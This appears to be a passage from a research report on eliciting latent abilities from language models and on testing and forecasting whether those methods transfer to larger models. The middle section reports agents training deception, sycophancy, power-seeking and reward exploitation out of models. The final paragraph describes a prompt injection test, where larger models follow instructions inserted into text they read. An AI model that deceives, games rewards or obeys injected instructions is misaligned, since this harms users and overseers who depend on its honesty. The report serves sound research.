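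Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post calls it only one of the best, and its PGR was well below 0.97. Nobody has reported how the top method would do on Claude Sonnet 4. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer, but gives little evidence about the others. The result was also a gain in points rather than a PGR, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.78.

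Wen and colleagues also expect some methods to fail on small models but work on more capable ones, as chain-of-thought prompting did. This might be true of ideas that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt, which mostly failed on the small models.

### Fixes that held on larger models

A second study from Anthropic's fellowship programme had more success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described agents that looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Only some of these fixes count as elicitation. A model that gives in to pressure and says something it knows is false is withholding the right answer, but a model that helps with a harmful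 request is already using its abilities.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. They wrote training programs, each of which could run for about half an hour on a single processor, and received scores based on three to five tests of the behaviour. Each test measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closed, and the score was the geometric mean of these results, which rewards programs that improve the model on every test. A program that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. The researchers rejected programs that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model.

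The share of the gap that the best programs closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. For all ten failures, the best program also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues then ran a selected program for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement held every time. Some of the larger models came from a different family. For example, the team moved a program for reducing power-seeking from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to a 14-billion-parameter Phi model. They had used the withheld test to choose which programs to move, so results on that test may somewhat overstate the improvement. They did not choose programs using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On Petri, the programs beat the untrained models in almost every comparison, at both sizes.

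Two features of the search may explain this. The agents had to improve several tests at once, and when the researchers let them tune on only one, the result did not generalise. Also, 74% of all proposals built their training data from the target model's own answers, and for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. When a program like this is moved to a new model, it collects new answers from that model. This requires a model that can produce a good answer under some conditions, which most models can presumably do when the alternative is to agree with an obvious mistake.

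A factor of 4.7 is small compared with the 10 or 100 that Cotra asked about, and none of the larger models in this test had more than 14 billion parameters. The agents also worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together. But they spent a week searching on each of those models, so the result shows that the search works on larger models, not that the finished programs still work when moved to a larger model.

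The trial on a production model was also a direct search. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimates that this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure, though that procedure has to cover more than these ten failures. Claude Sonnet 5 tuned its data on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, which may have raised the score.

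Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A successor may go through a lot of this training, so a developer could make it honest with 2,400 examples, train it for weeks on programming tasks, and find that it had become less honest.

Still, a method need not transfer to meet Cotra's requirement if agents can find a new one for each model at about $4 an hour, as Chen and colleagues estimate, because people would do hardly any more work. But the agents need a reliable score to search against. The search for weak-to-strong methods had a server that held the correct labels, and the search for alignment fixes had published tests, but neither would exist for medical advice that no physician can judge.

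### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Some methods raise scores for reasons that have little to do with the method. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally gives a model a reward of 1 for an answer that a computer can confirm and 0 otherwise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with bad ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They measured the effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

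| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Answer that matches a wrong label | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. A team working only with this model could have tried almost any reward and concluded that it had found a good method. The bad rewards often brought no gain on other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test such methods on several kinds of model.

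Their explanation involves *clipping*, a rule that keeps each training step small. The training algorithm has the model write several answers to a question, then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. Once a token's probability has risen by more than, say, 20% within a step, clipping ignores further pushes upwards but still counts pushes downwards. After a fall of more than 20%, it ignores further pushes downwards but still counts pushes upwards. With random rewards, pushes in both directions are equally common. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever takes effect, and it favours pushes upwards. Training on random rewards therefore makes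 tokens that were already likely even more likely.

Whether this helps depends on what the model was already likely to write. For example, *Spurious Rewards* reports that the Qwen mathematics models tend to reason by writing computer code without running it. Strengthening this habit raises the score if it usually leads to correct answers. A model with less useful habits doesn't benefit in this way.

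### Reasoning or memory?

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after the Qwen model was released, neither model reproduced any.

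In one case, a related Qwen model received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7, even though the opening words don't give enough information to work out the rest of the question or its answer.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems by computer, each with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined its performance. The researchers conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall memorised answers.

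Their account relies on the same clipping mechanism as Shao and colleagues' but differs on what the mechanism strengthened. Clipping could strengthen remembered answers too, since the model was already likely to write them. The memorisation is well established, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that it caused the gains. Long sums differ from competition problems in more ways than being new, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. New competition problems are a closer comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, an exam whose questions Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete when shown only part of them.

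*Exploration vs Exploitation*, a December 2025 paper on the clipping mechanism, reports that its training problems do not appear among the sources listed by the developer of Qwen2.5-Math. This is some evidence against contamination, but the list may be incomplete, and the model could have seen the test problems even if it never saw the training problems.

Part of the gain may have come from overcoming a poor prompt, rather than from memory or new habits. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in conversation markers, substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Much of the apparent benefit of training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the format. Members of the original team later found a seemingly meaningless prompt, described in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over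 the default prompt. Random rewards had raised it by about as much, which suggests that almost any training can look like elicitation when the starting prompt is poor.

*Checking the Checkers* lists a third explanation, that stronger models benefit from random rewards whatever their family, and leaves the question open. An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) narrows it by comparing two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One came from the end of pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other had trained on 5 billion more, an increase of about 0.1%. Both then trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, but the results differed, which neither model size nor answer quality can explain. What a model has recently learned can apparently determine whether a method works, even when the model is otherwise almost unchanged.

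How much correct training examples help can also depend on a model's background. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model and an older Qwen model of the same size on the same few hundred worked solutions. The newer model did far better on competition mathematics, which they attribute to the mathematical knowledge it had gained in pretraining. This is plausible, since a few hundred solutions can't teach the whole subject. But Qwen2.5's training text seems to contain some well-known test problems, so part of the newer model's lead may have come from having memorized them.

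### Carrying an ability from one model to another

The methods described so far transfer a procedure to the new model, whereas Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) transfer part of a model's internal activity. Their Master Key Hypothesis is that an ability such as step-by-step reasoning corresponds to a direction in this activity, and that a simple linear transformation can convert the direction from one model to another. Adding the converted direction to the second model's activity should bring out the same behaviour.

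Their method, called Unlock, has three stages. The researchers first run a source model on a set of questions in two conditions, for example with a prompt to reason step by step and with a prompt to give only the answer. The average difference between the two patterns of activity is the direction:

direction = average of (activity with step-by-step prompt − activity with direct prompt)

Next, they run the source and target models on the same questions, reduce each model's activity to a few main dimensions, and find the linear transformation that best predicts the target's activity from the source's. Finally, they use this transformation to convert the direction, and add the result to the target's activity at every layer as it answers. This changes none of the target's parameters, and the first two stages need no correct answers. But the researchers tune settings such as the strength of the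 addition on a separate set of questions, which presumably requires some correct answers.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the model was prompted for only the answer. The last column gives the same model's accuracy when it was prompted for reasoning.

| Target model | Direct prompt | With the added direction | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0% | 74.4% (from the 7B model) | 77.3% |
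| Qwen1.5-7B | 9.2% | 56.0% (from the 14B model) | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0% | 60.1% (from the 2B model) | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.8% | 9.5% (from the 9B model) | 13.3% |

The Gemma results are the most informative. The small model can hardly solve these problems even when it reasons, yet the direction taken from it raised the large model's score by 57 points. The small model only had to change its behaviour in the right way when asked to reason, because the large model already had the skill. Transfer from the large model to the small one helped little because the small model lacked the skill. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method can bring out a dormant ability but can't add a missing one.

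This is encouraging for anyone who wants to supervise a stronger model with a weaker one. But a prompt of a few words does slightly better in every row of the table, so the result is useful mostly for understanding.

The researchers therefore also tried an ability that prompting alone does not bring out. They took the difference between a base model and the version its developer had trained further, and applied this "direction" to a larger base model, with both models already reasoning step by step. On one set of mathematics problems, a direction from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B's score from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of the fully trained 14-billion-parameter model. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the fully trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.6%, and 67.8% is probably well short of what the larger one can do. On the same problems, a direction from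 a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model raised the 8-billion version's score from 50.7% to 54.0% at best, about a sixth of the gain from full training, which raised it to 70.6%.

Most of these transfers were between models of the same family, with the larger model at most a few times the size of the smaller one. Preliminary tests between families also showed gains for step-by-step reasoning.

### What the new model has to supply

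Each of these methods used something already in the model, and its success elsewhere depended on whether the new model or task had the same thing.

| Method | What it relied on | Where it went | Was it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second weak-to-strong method | Good answers from the untrained student | Code | Much less than on mathematics |
| Posterior labels | Clear preferences in the base model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Not when asked for a single token |
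| Alignment fixes | Good answers the model can already give | Models up to 4.7 times larger | Apparently yes |
| Random rewards | Useful habits, remembered answers, or a poor starting prompt | Llama 3 and OLMo 2 | Mostly not |
| A few hundred worked solutions | Mathematical knowledge from pretraining | An older Qwen model | Much less |
| Unlock | Ability to solve problems by reasoning | Larger Gemma and Qwen models | Yes |

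Model size seldom decided whether a method worked on a new model. Random rewards helped one model but failed on others of about the same size, while the alignment fixes kept working on models of different sizes and families. When size did matter, as with Unlock, larger models usually had more of what the method needed.

A weakness of the table's explanation is that anyone can say after a failure that the new model must have lacked something. The explanation is useful only if researchers measure that ingredient separately. This is easy for posterior labels, since the margins on Claude Sonnet 4 were available before any training on the corrected labels. For alignment fixes, a team could count how often the new model gives a good answer unprompted. For random rewards, the partial-question test shows how much of a benchmark a model remembers.

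A low measurement can result from the method used, even when the model has what is being measured. Gemma 2 2B probably lacks the skill for GSM8K, since it did badly with every method the researchers tried, but Claude Sonnet 4's weak preferences may only reflect how the researchers asked.

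## Which tests tell a method that scales from an artefact, and can its effect on the next model be forecast?

When a score rises after a new prompt or a new kind of training, the cause may be the method, a peculiarity of the model, the model's earlier exposure to the questions, or luck. No single experiment can separate these explanations, but seven tests together can largely separate them.

### What each test can settle

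The easiest test is to try the method on several sizes of one model family, whose members share most of their training data and design. A gain that appears at 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters doesn't depend on one size, but it may still depend on a peculiarity the whole family shares. Most families are also too small to establish a trend. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to forecast large models' scores from smaller members of the same family. For Qwen1.5 and OPT, the forecasts were accurate on one task and wrong on another. Such forecasts usually needed at least five models, and most open model families come in three to five sizes.

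Testing a method on other model families and later generations can reveal that its effect depends on a peculiarity of one family. Shao and colleagues found this way that random rewards help mainly Qwen models. But models from different companies differ in size, data and training all at once, so a failure doesn't show which difference caused it. For example, the posterior-label method failed on Claude Sonnet 4, which differs from the small Qwen student in all three.

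A placebo resembles the method but lacks the part that is supposed to raise the score. For a prompt, it can be an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and for reinforcement learning it can be random rewards. If the placebo raises the score as much as the method does, the gain is real but the explanation for it is wrong. Researchers have to run the placebo on the same model as the method. A team that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct rewards and tried random ones only on Llama 3 would have missed that random rewards improve Qwen too.

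A model can't have memorised problems written after its training data ends. If a method still improves results on such problems, memorised answers don't explain the gain. But the new problems may be easier or harder than the old ones, and the model may have trained on thousands of similar ones. They also go out of date, since a set written in March is no longer new to a model whose training data runs to September.

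Suppose a method adds 6 points to a small model's score and 3 to its successor's. The smaller gain could mean that the method works less well on the successor, or that the successor has less hidden ability to draw out. Telling which requires measuring the best score each model can reach. Fine-tuning gives only a rough estimate of that score, and it gives none when nobody knows the correct answers.

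Scores don't measure human work, so researchers also need to count the hours spent at each size, including those spent on failed prompts, settings and checking. If a team needed 4 hours on a small model and 40 on a large one to recover the same share of the gap, the method would appear to scale if judged by scores alone. The hours can be hard to compare, because a team that starts with the small model will be quicker on the large one through practice. Giving each model to a different team avoids this, but the teams' skills may differ.

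When a method fails on a new model, researchers can nearly always find a reason why the model was unsuitable. This is harder if they recorded a prediction before the test. A useful prediction specifies the model, questions, prompt, scoring rule and range of results that would count as a failure. Even a precise prediction may come true by luck, and one success is weak evidence that the method will work on later models.

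### How much of a gain is chance?

A test contains a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

On 198 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points. The difference between two such scores from independent runs has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. If a prompt has no effect, the difference will fall within about 8 points (1.96 standard errors) of zero 95% of the time. It will be 5 points or more in either direction about one time in five, so a 5-point gain is weak evidence that the prompt helps.

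Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two runs question by question. Questions that are hard for a model without the prompt are usually hard with it too, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0.5, the standard error in the example drops from 4 points to 2.8. A 5-point difference would then arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it is stronger evidence than before but still misses the usual 5% standard. A drop of this size seems to be typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single score.

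Pairing the answers by question shows how many changed in each direction, which helps distinguish a real gain from chance. Suppose a prompt raises the number of correct answers from 158 to 168. If it corrected 14 answers and spoiled 4, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 20, the gain would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time.

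Repeated runs reduce a different kind of noise. Wang separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which arises because the test contains these questions and not others. Their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add up to the total, and averaging several answers reduces only the first. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from impossible to certain. Averaging K answers to each question then leaves

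(1 + 2/K) / 3

of the original variance. Two answers remove a third of it and four remove half, but no number removes more than two thirds. Making the model less random is no substitute, because this can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which averaging can't reduce.

Using pairing and averaging together makes it possible to detect smaller differences between models than using either alone. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one answer per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

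A test looks more precise than it is when related questions are treated as independent. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A medical benchmark with ten questions about each patient would have the same problem.

Showing that a gain has shrunk takes more data than showing that it exists. On a 198-question test, if each gain has a paired standard error of 2.8 points, the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 4 points. A prompt that adds 8 points on one model and 4 on its successor may therefore not have weakened at all. Establishing that it had weakened would take nearly 800 questions, or repeated answers to the same questions.

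### What the scoring rule does to the result

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each under several prompts. They counted the questions passed at three thresholds of 100, 90 and 51 correct answers. One comparison tested an instruction to reply in the form "The correct answer is [answer]". The table shows how many percentage points this instruction added to the share of questions passed.

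| Rule for passing a question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all 100 attempts | +12.1 | +8.6 |
| Right in at least 90 | +10.1 | +5.6 |
| Right in at least 51 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The instruction looks like a good elicitation method under the strictest rule but has no measurable effect on either model under the loosest. It apparently made the models more consistent on questions they already got right most of the time. The added consistency matters to a patient who asks once, but it would add little for someone who asks many times and takes the majority answer.

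Another common rule counts a question as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds. A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt will pass about 95% of the time. A method that only made a model's answers more varied could raise this score while lowering the strict one.

Meincke and colleagues also report that neither model significantly beat guessing under the strictest rule, but they use a guessing rate of 25%, which is the rate for a single attempt. A model that guessed anew each time would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row, so passing about 30% of the questions is far better than guessing.

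The same experiment also replaced "Please answer" with "I order you to answer", a change close to a placebo. For GPT-4o, this changed the rate of correct answers on single questions by up to about 60 percentage points in either direction, but made no significant difference overall. A test on only a handful of questions could therefore have shown a large gain or a large loss.

A scoring rule can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such jumps come from the choice of metric. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument by saying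 that researchers usually see emergence when they accept only an exact answer, even though the probability the model assigns to the correct answer may be rising smoothly.

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the chance of getting each token right is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at four increasing model sizes, the scores are 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Scoring this way can also distort how an elicitation method appears to scale. A prompt that adds 5 percentage points to the chance for each token adds less than 1 point to the smallest model's score and 25 points to the largest model's. The prompt would seem to work only on large models, even though its effect on each token was the same at every size.

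The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. When Snell and colleagues scored two multiple-choice tests by the probability of the correct answer, they still found a sudden rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps and leave others. Sometimes a strict scoring rule also measures what people want, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

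### Three methods compared

Researchers have run more of these tests on chain-of-thought prompting than on the posterior-label method or the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards. The entries below draw on a handful of studies of each method, so "not tested" means that none of those studies ran the test, though others may have.

| Test | Chain-of-thought prompting | Posterior labels | Reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
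|---|---|---|---|
| Several sizes in one family | Passed on the larger PaLM models, failed on the smallest | Not tested | Main results cover one size |
| Several families and generations | Passed until about 2022, mixed since | Failed on Claude Sonnet 4 | Random rewards mostly failed elsewhere |
| Placebo | Failed on two pattern-finding tests, where irrelevant text did better | Not tested | Failed on MATH-500, where random rewards gave almost three quarters of the gain |
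| New problems | Not tested | Not tested | Passed with correct rewards, failed with random ones |
| Measured ceiling | Not tested | Passed on Qwen (PGR 0.78), not measured on Claude Sonnet 4 | Not tested |
| Human hours | Not counted, but one prompt serves every size | Not counted | Not counted, but a computer checks the answers |
| Recorded prediction | Passed on models from mid-2024 | None | None |

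The Qwen results show how much conclusions can depend on the test questions. Random rewards did nearly as well as correct ones on MATH-500, so a team using only that benchmark might have dismissed reward training altogether. Testing only on the new arithmetic problems would have shown that correct rewards work, but not that random ones can raise a well-known benchmark score.

The 0.78 for posterior labels may be too high, because the agents that found the method were in effect tuning on the test. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting are well established, but its ceiling has not been measured.

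### Forecasting from models that already exist

Ruan and colleagues made the recorded prediction for chain-of-thought prompting. They wanted to know whether researchers could forecast a method's benefit on strong models from its benefit on weak ones. Each model family has only a few sizes, so they combined 77 base models from 21 families. Some companies get more ability than others from the same amount of training compute, so they measured each model's ability by its scores on eight standard tests instead.

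Those scores tend to rise and fall together, and three numbers per model capture about 97% of the variation. The first, a weighted average of all the tests, captures nearly 80% by itself. If S stands for these numbers, C for training compute and Y for the score to be forecast, the method assumes that

log(Y / (1 − Y)) = β · S + α

S = θ × log C + ν

All families share the same α and β, but θ and ν differ by family. The left-hand side of the first equation keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%.

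Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then tested the curves on 30 stronger models. For GSM8K, they fitted one curve for prompts with examples but no reasoning steps, one for chain-of-thought prompts, and one for a majority vote over five chain-of-thought answers. All three predicted the stronger models' scores well, and more reliably than forecasts from compute or model size.

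They also expressed each curve in terms of the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to reach the same ability. With C in units of 10²¹ operations, the curves are:

- Direct answers: log(Y / (1 − Y)) = 1.09 × log₁₀ C − 4.77
- Chain of thought: log(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.04 × log₁₀ C − 5.53
- Chain of thought with voting: log(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.19 × log₁₀ C − 5.74

The table gives the scores calculated from these formulas. The first two rows correspond to Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, and the other two extend the curves.

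| C | Direct answers | Chain of thought | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6.5% | 16.7% | 17.9% |
| 840 | 17.0% | 60.7% | 66.0% |
| 8,400 | 37.9% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 84,000 | 64.5% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting grows from about 10 points to 44 and then 54. It falls to 34 in the last row because the chain-of-thought score has almost reached 100% while direct answers are still improving. Voting adds the most in the second row and less than a point in the last.

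Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024. In September they checked them against 20 models released since, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than twice the size of any model in the original set. The forecasts were reasonable, although the one for direct answers was somewhat off. That error also affects the forecast of the gain, because the gain is the difference between two curves.

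A more serious problem is that the curves describe base models. A forecast gain of 54 points depends on a stronger model still answering directly unless the prompt asks for steps, but developers soon trained models to write out steps by default. The forecast could be right about the score with chain-of-thought prompting and still badly overestimate how much the prompt adds. Researchers also need a new model's scores on the standard tests to place it on the curve. Before the model exists, they must estimate its ability from the compute its developer plans to use, which works only within a model family.

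Later attempts to forecast scores on particular tasks have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on forecasting these scores from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The scores closely followed a simple trend only 39% of the time, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that well-chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but don't remove it.

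Two other papers compared ways of representing ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that an alternative to Ruan and colleagues' method had smaller errors on 12 of 19 held-out tasks, and that model size alone gave the worst forecasts. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a scaling law based on underlying skills, using model families excluded from the fitting. A simpler forecast from compute and model family did slightly better. Forecasts may therefore not need an elaborate measure of ability, as long as they use more than model size.

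*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses a question closer to elicitation: how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the training methods of the day. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a boundary that only a small share of them should exceed. The researchers fitted the boundary to earlier generations and tested it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models on each side of it was within 2% of the forecast. But the boundary for mathematical reasoning kept rising. Developers have worked hard on training models to reason about mathematics, and a forecast based on pretraining compute can't account for new training methods.

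Elicitation makes a large difference to forecasts about agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, checked six forecasting methods against past results for 38 models. They then forecast that at the beginning of 2026, general-purpose agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and the best agents would score 87%. They warned that these figures might be too low, because they had not allowed for recent gains from giving models more computation when they answer.

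### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If every available model scores at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues got around this with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lets a model start succeeding at a task while it is still too weak to succeed with a prompt, and training on more examples lets even weaker models succeed. The researchers measured how strong a model must be to start succeeding as they reduced the number of examples, then extrapolated to the handful that fit in a prompt.

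They used pretraining loss, L, to measure how far a model's training has progressed, and described the score by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A is how fast it rises after that. The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + c

For example, suppose models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.2 with 8,000 examples, 2.1 with 800 and 2.0 with 80. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the required loss by 0.1, so a prompt with 8 examples should begin to work at a loss of about 1.9.

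Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, then checked its forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, the forecast starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss. A gap of 0.1 in loss is equivalent to a difference of about 10% in the probability a model typically gives to the next token.

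The forecasts didn't reach very far ahead. On general knowledge, the ability first appeared at 4.3 times the compute of the models used for the earliest successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. In mathematics, one forecast failed even though another, made from weaker models, had succeeded. Cotra asked about models 10 or 100 times bigger, and a model ten times bigger takes about 100 times the compute if the training data grows in proportion.

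The researchers also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. The forecasts could be useful either way, but if fine-tuning speeds up development, they would not be evidence that the smaller model had a hidden ability.

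*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses hints instead of fine-tuning. It gives small models versions of a test with hints of different strengths, and fits one formula that predicts accuracy from compute and hint strength. Setting the hint strength to zero gives a forecast of larger models' accuracy without hints.

### When a trend changes direction

The maximum possible score limits how much a method can add, even if its gains have grown steadily with model size. If a prompt adds 4, 8 and 12 points at three successive sizes, a linear trend predicts a gain of 16 points for the next model. But if that model scores 90% without the prompt, the gain can't exceed 10 points. A forecaster should therefore predict the scores with and without the method separately, as Ruan and colleagues did, and then subtract.

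Trends can also reverse when scores have plenty of room to improve. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions on subjects such as health and law that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The models tested included GPT-3, and the best was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had expected larger models to do worse if models learn false answers from human writing, and they thought that fine-tuning models to do something other than imitate text was more promising than making them larger.

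Someone who extended that trend in 2021 would have forecast still less truthful models. The scores that Ruan and colleagues collected three years later show the decline in two families of base models and the opposite in two others:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 48% (70 million parameters) | 33% (12 billion) |
| OPT | 43% (125 million) | 35% (66 billion) |
| Llama | 34% (7 billion) | 43% (65 billion) |
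| Qwen1.5 | 38% (0.5 billion) | 60% (72 billion) |

Size can't explain the difference between OPT and Llama, because their largest models are about equally big. The amount of training data may matter, since the Llama and Qwen1.5 models were trained on 1 to 4 trillion tokens, and Pythia and OPT on 300 billion or fewer. The newer models' training text may also have included the questions or articles about them.

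A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected other tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on six of eleven of these tasks rose again in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks showed a steady decline, and adding intermediate steps made scores rise with size on many of them. But someone had to write the example and the steps for each task, which is the kind of human work Cotra wanted methods to avoid.

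One suggested cause of the U-shape is that these tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one. A medium-sized model may be just capable enough to do the easier task, while a larger one can recognise the real task.

Improvement with model size can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a prompt injection test, in which the text a model is processing contains an instruction it should ignore. Scores rose at first as models grew, then fell, and the paper suggests that this weakness is likely to persist in larger models. A medical model that reads patients' records could get worse in the same way, because as it gets better at following instructions, it may also follow those someone has inserted into a record.
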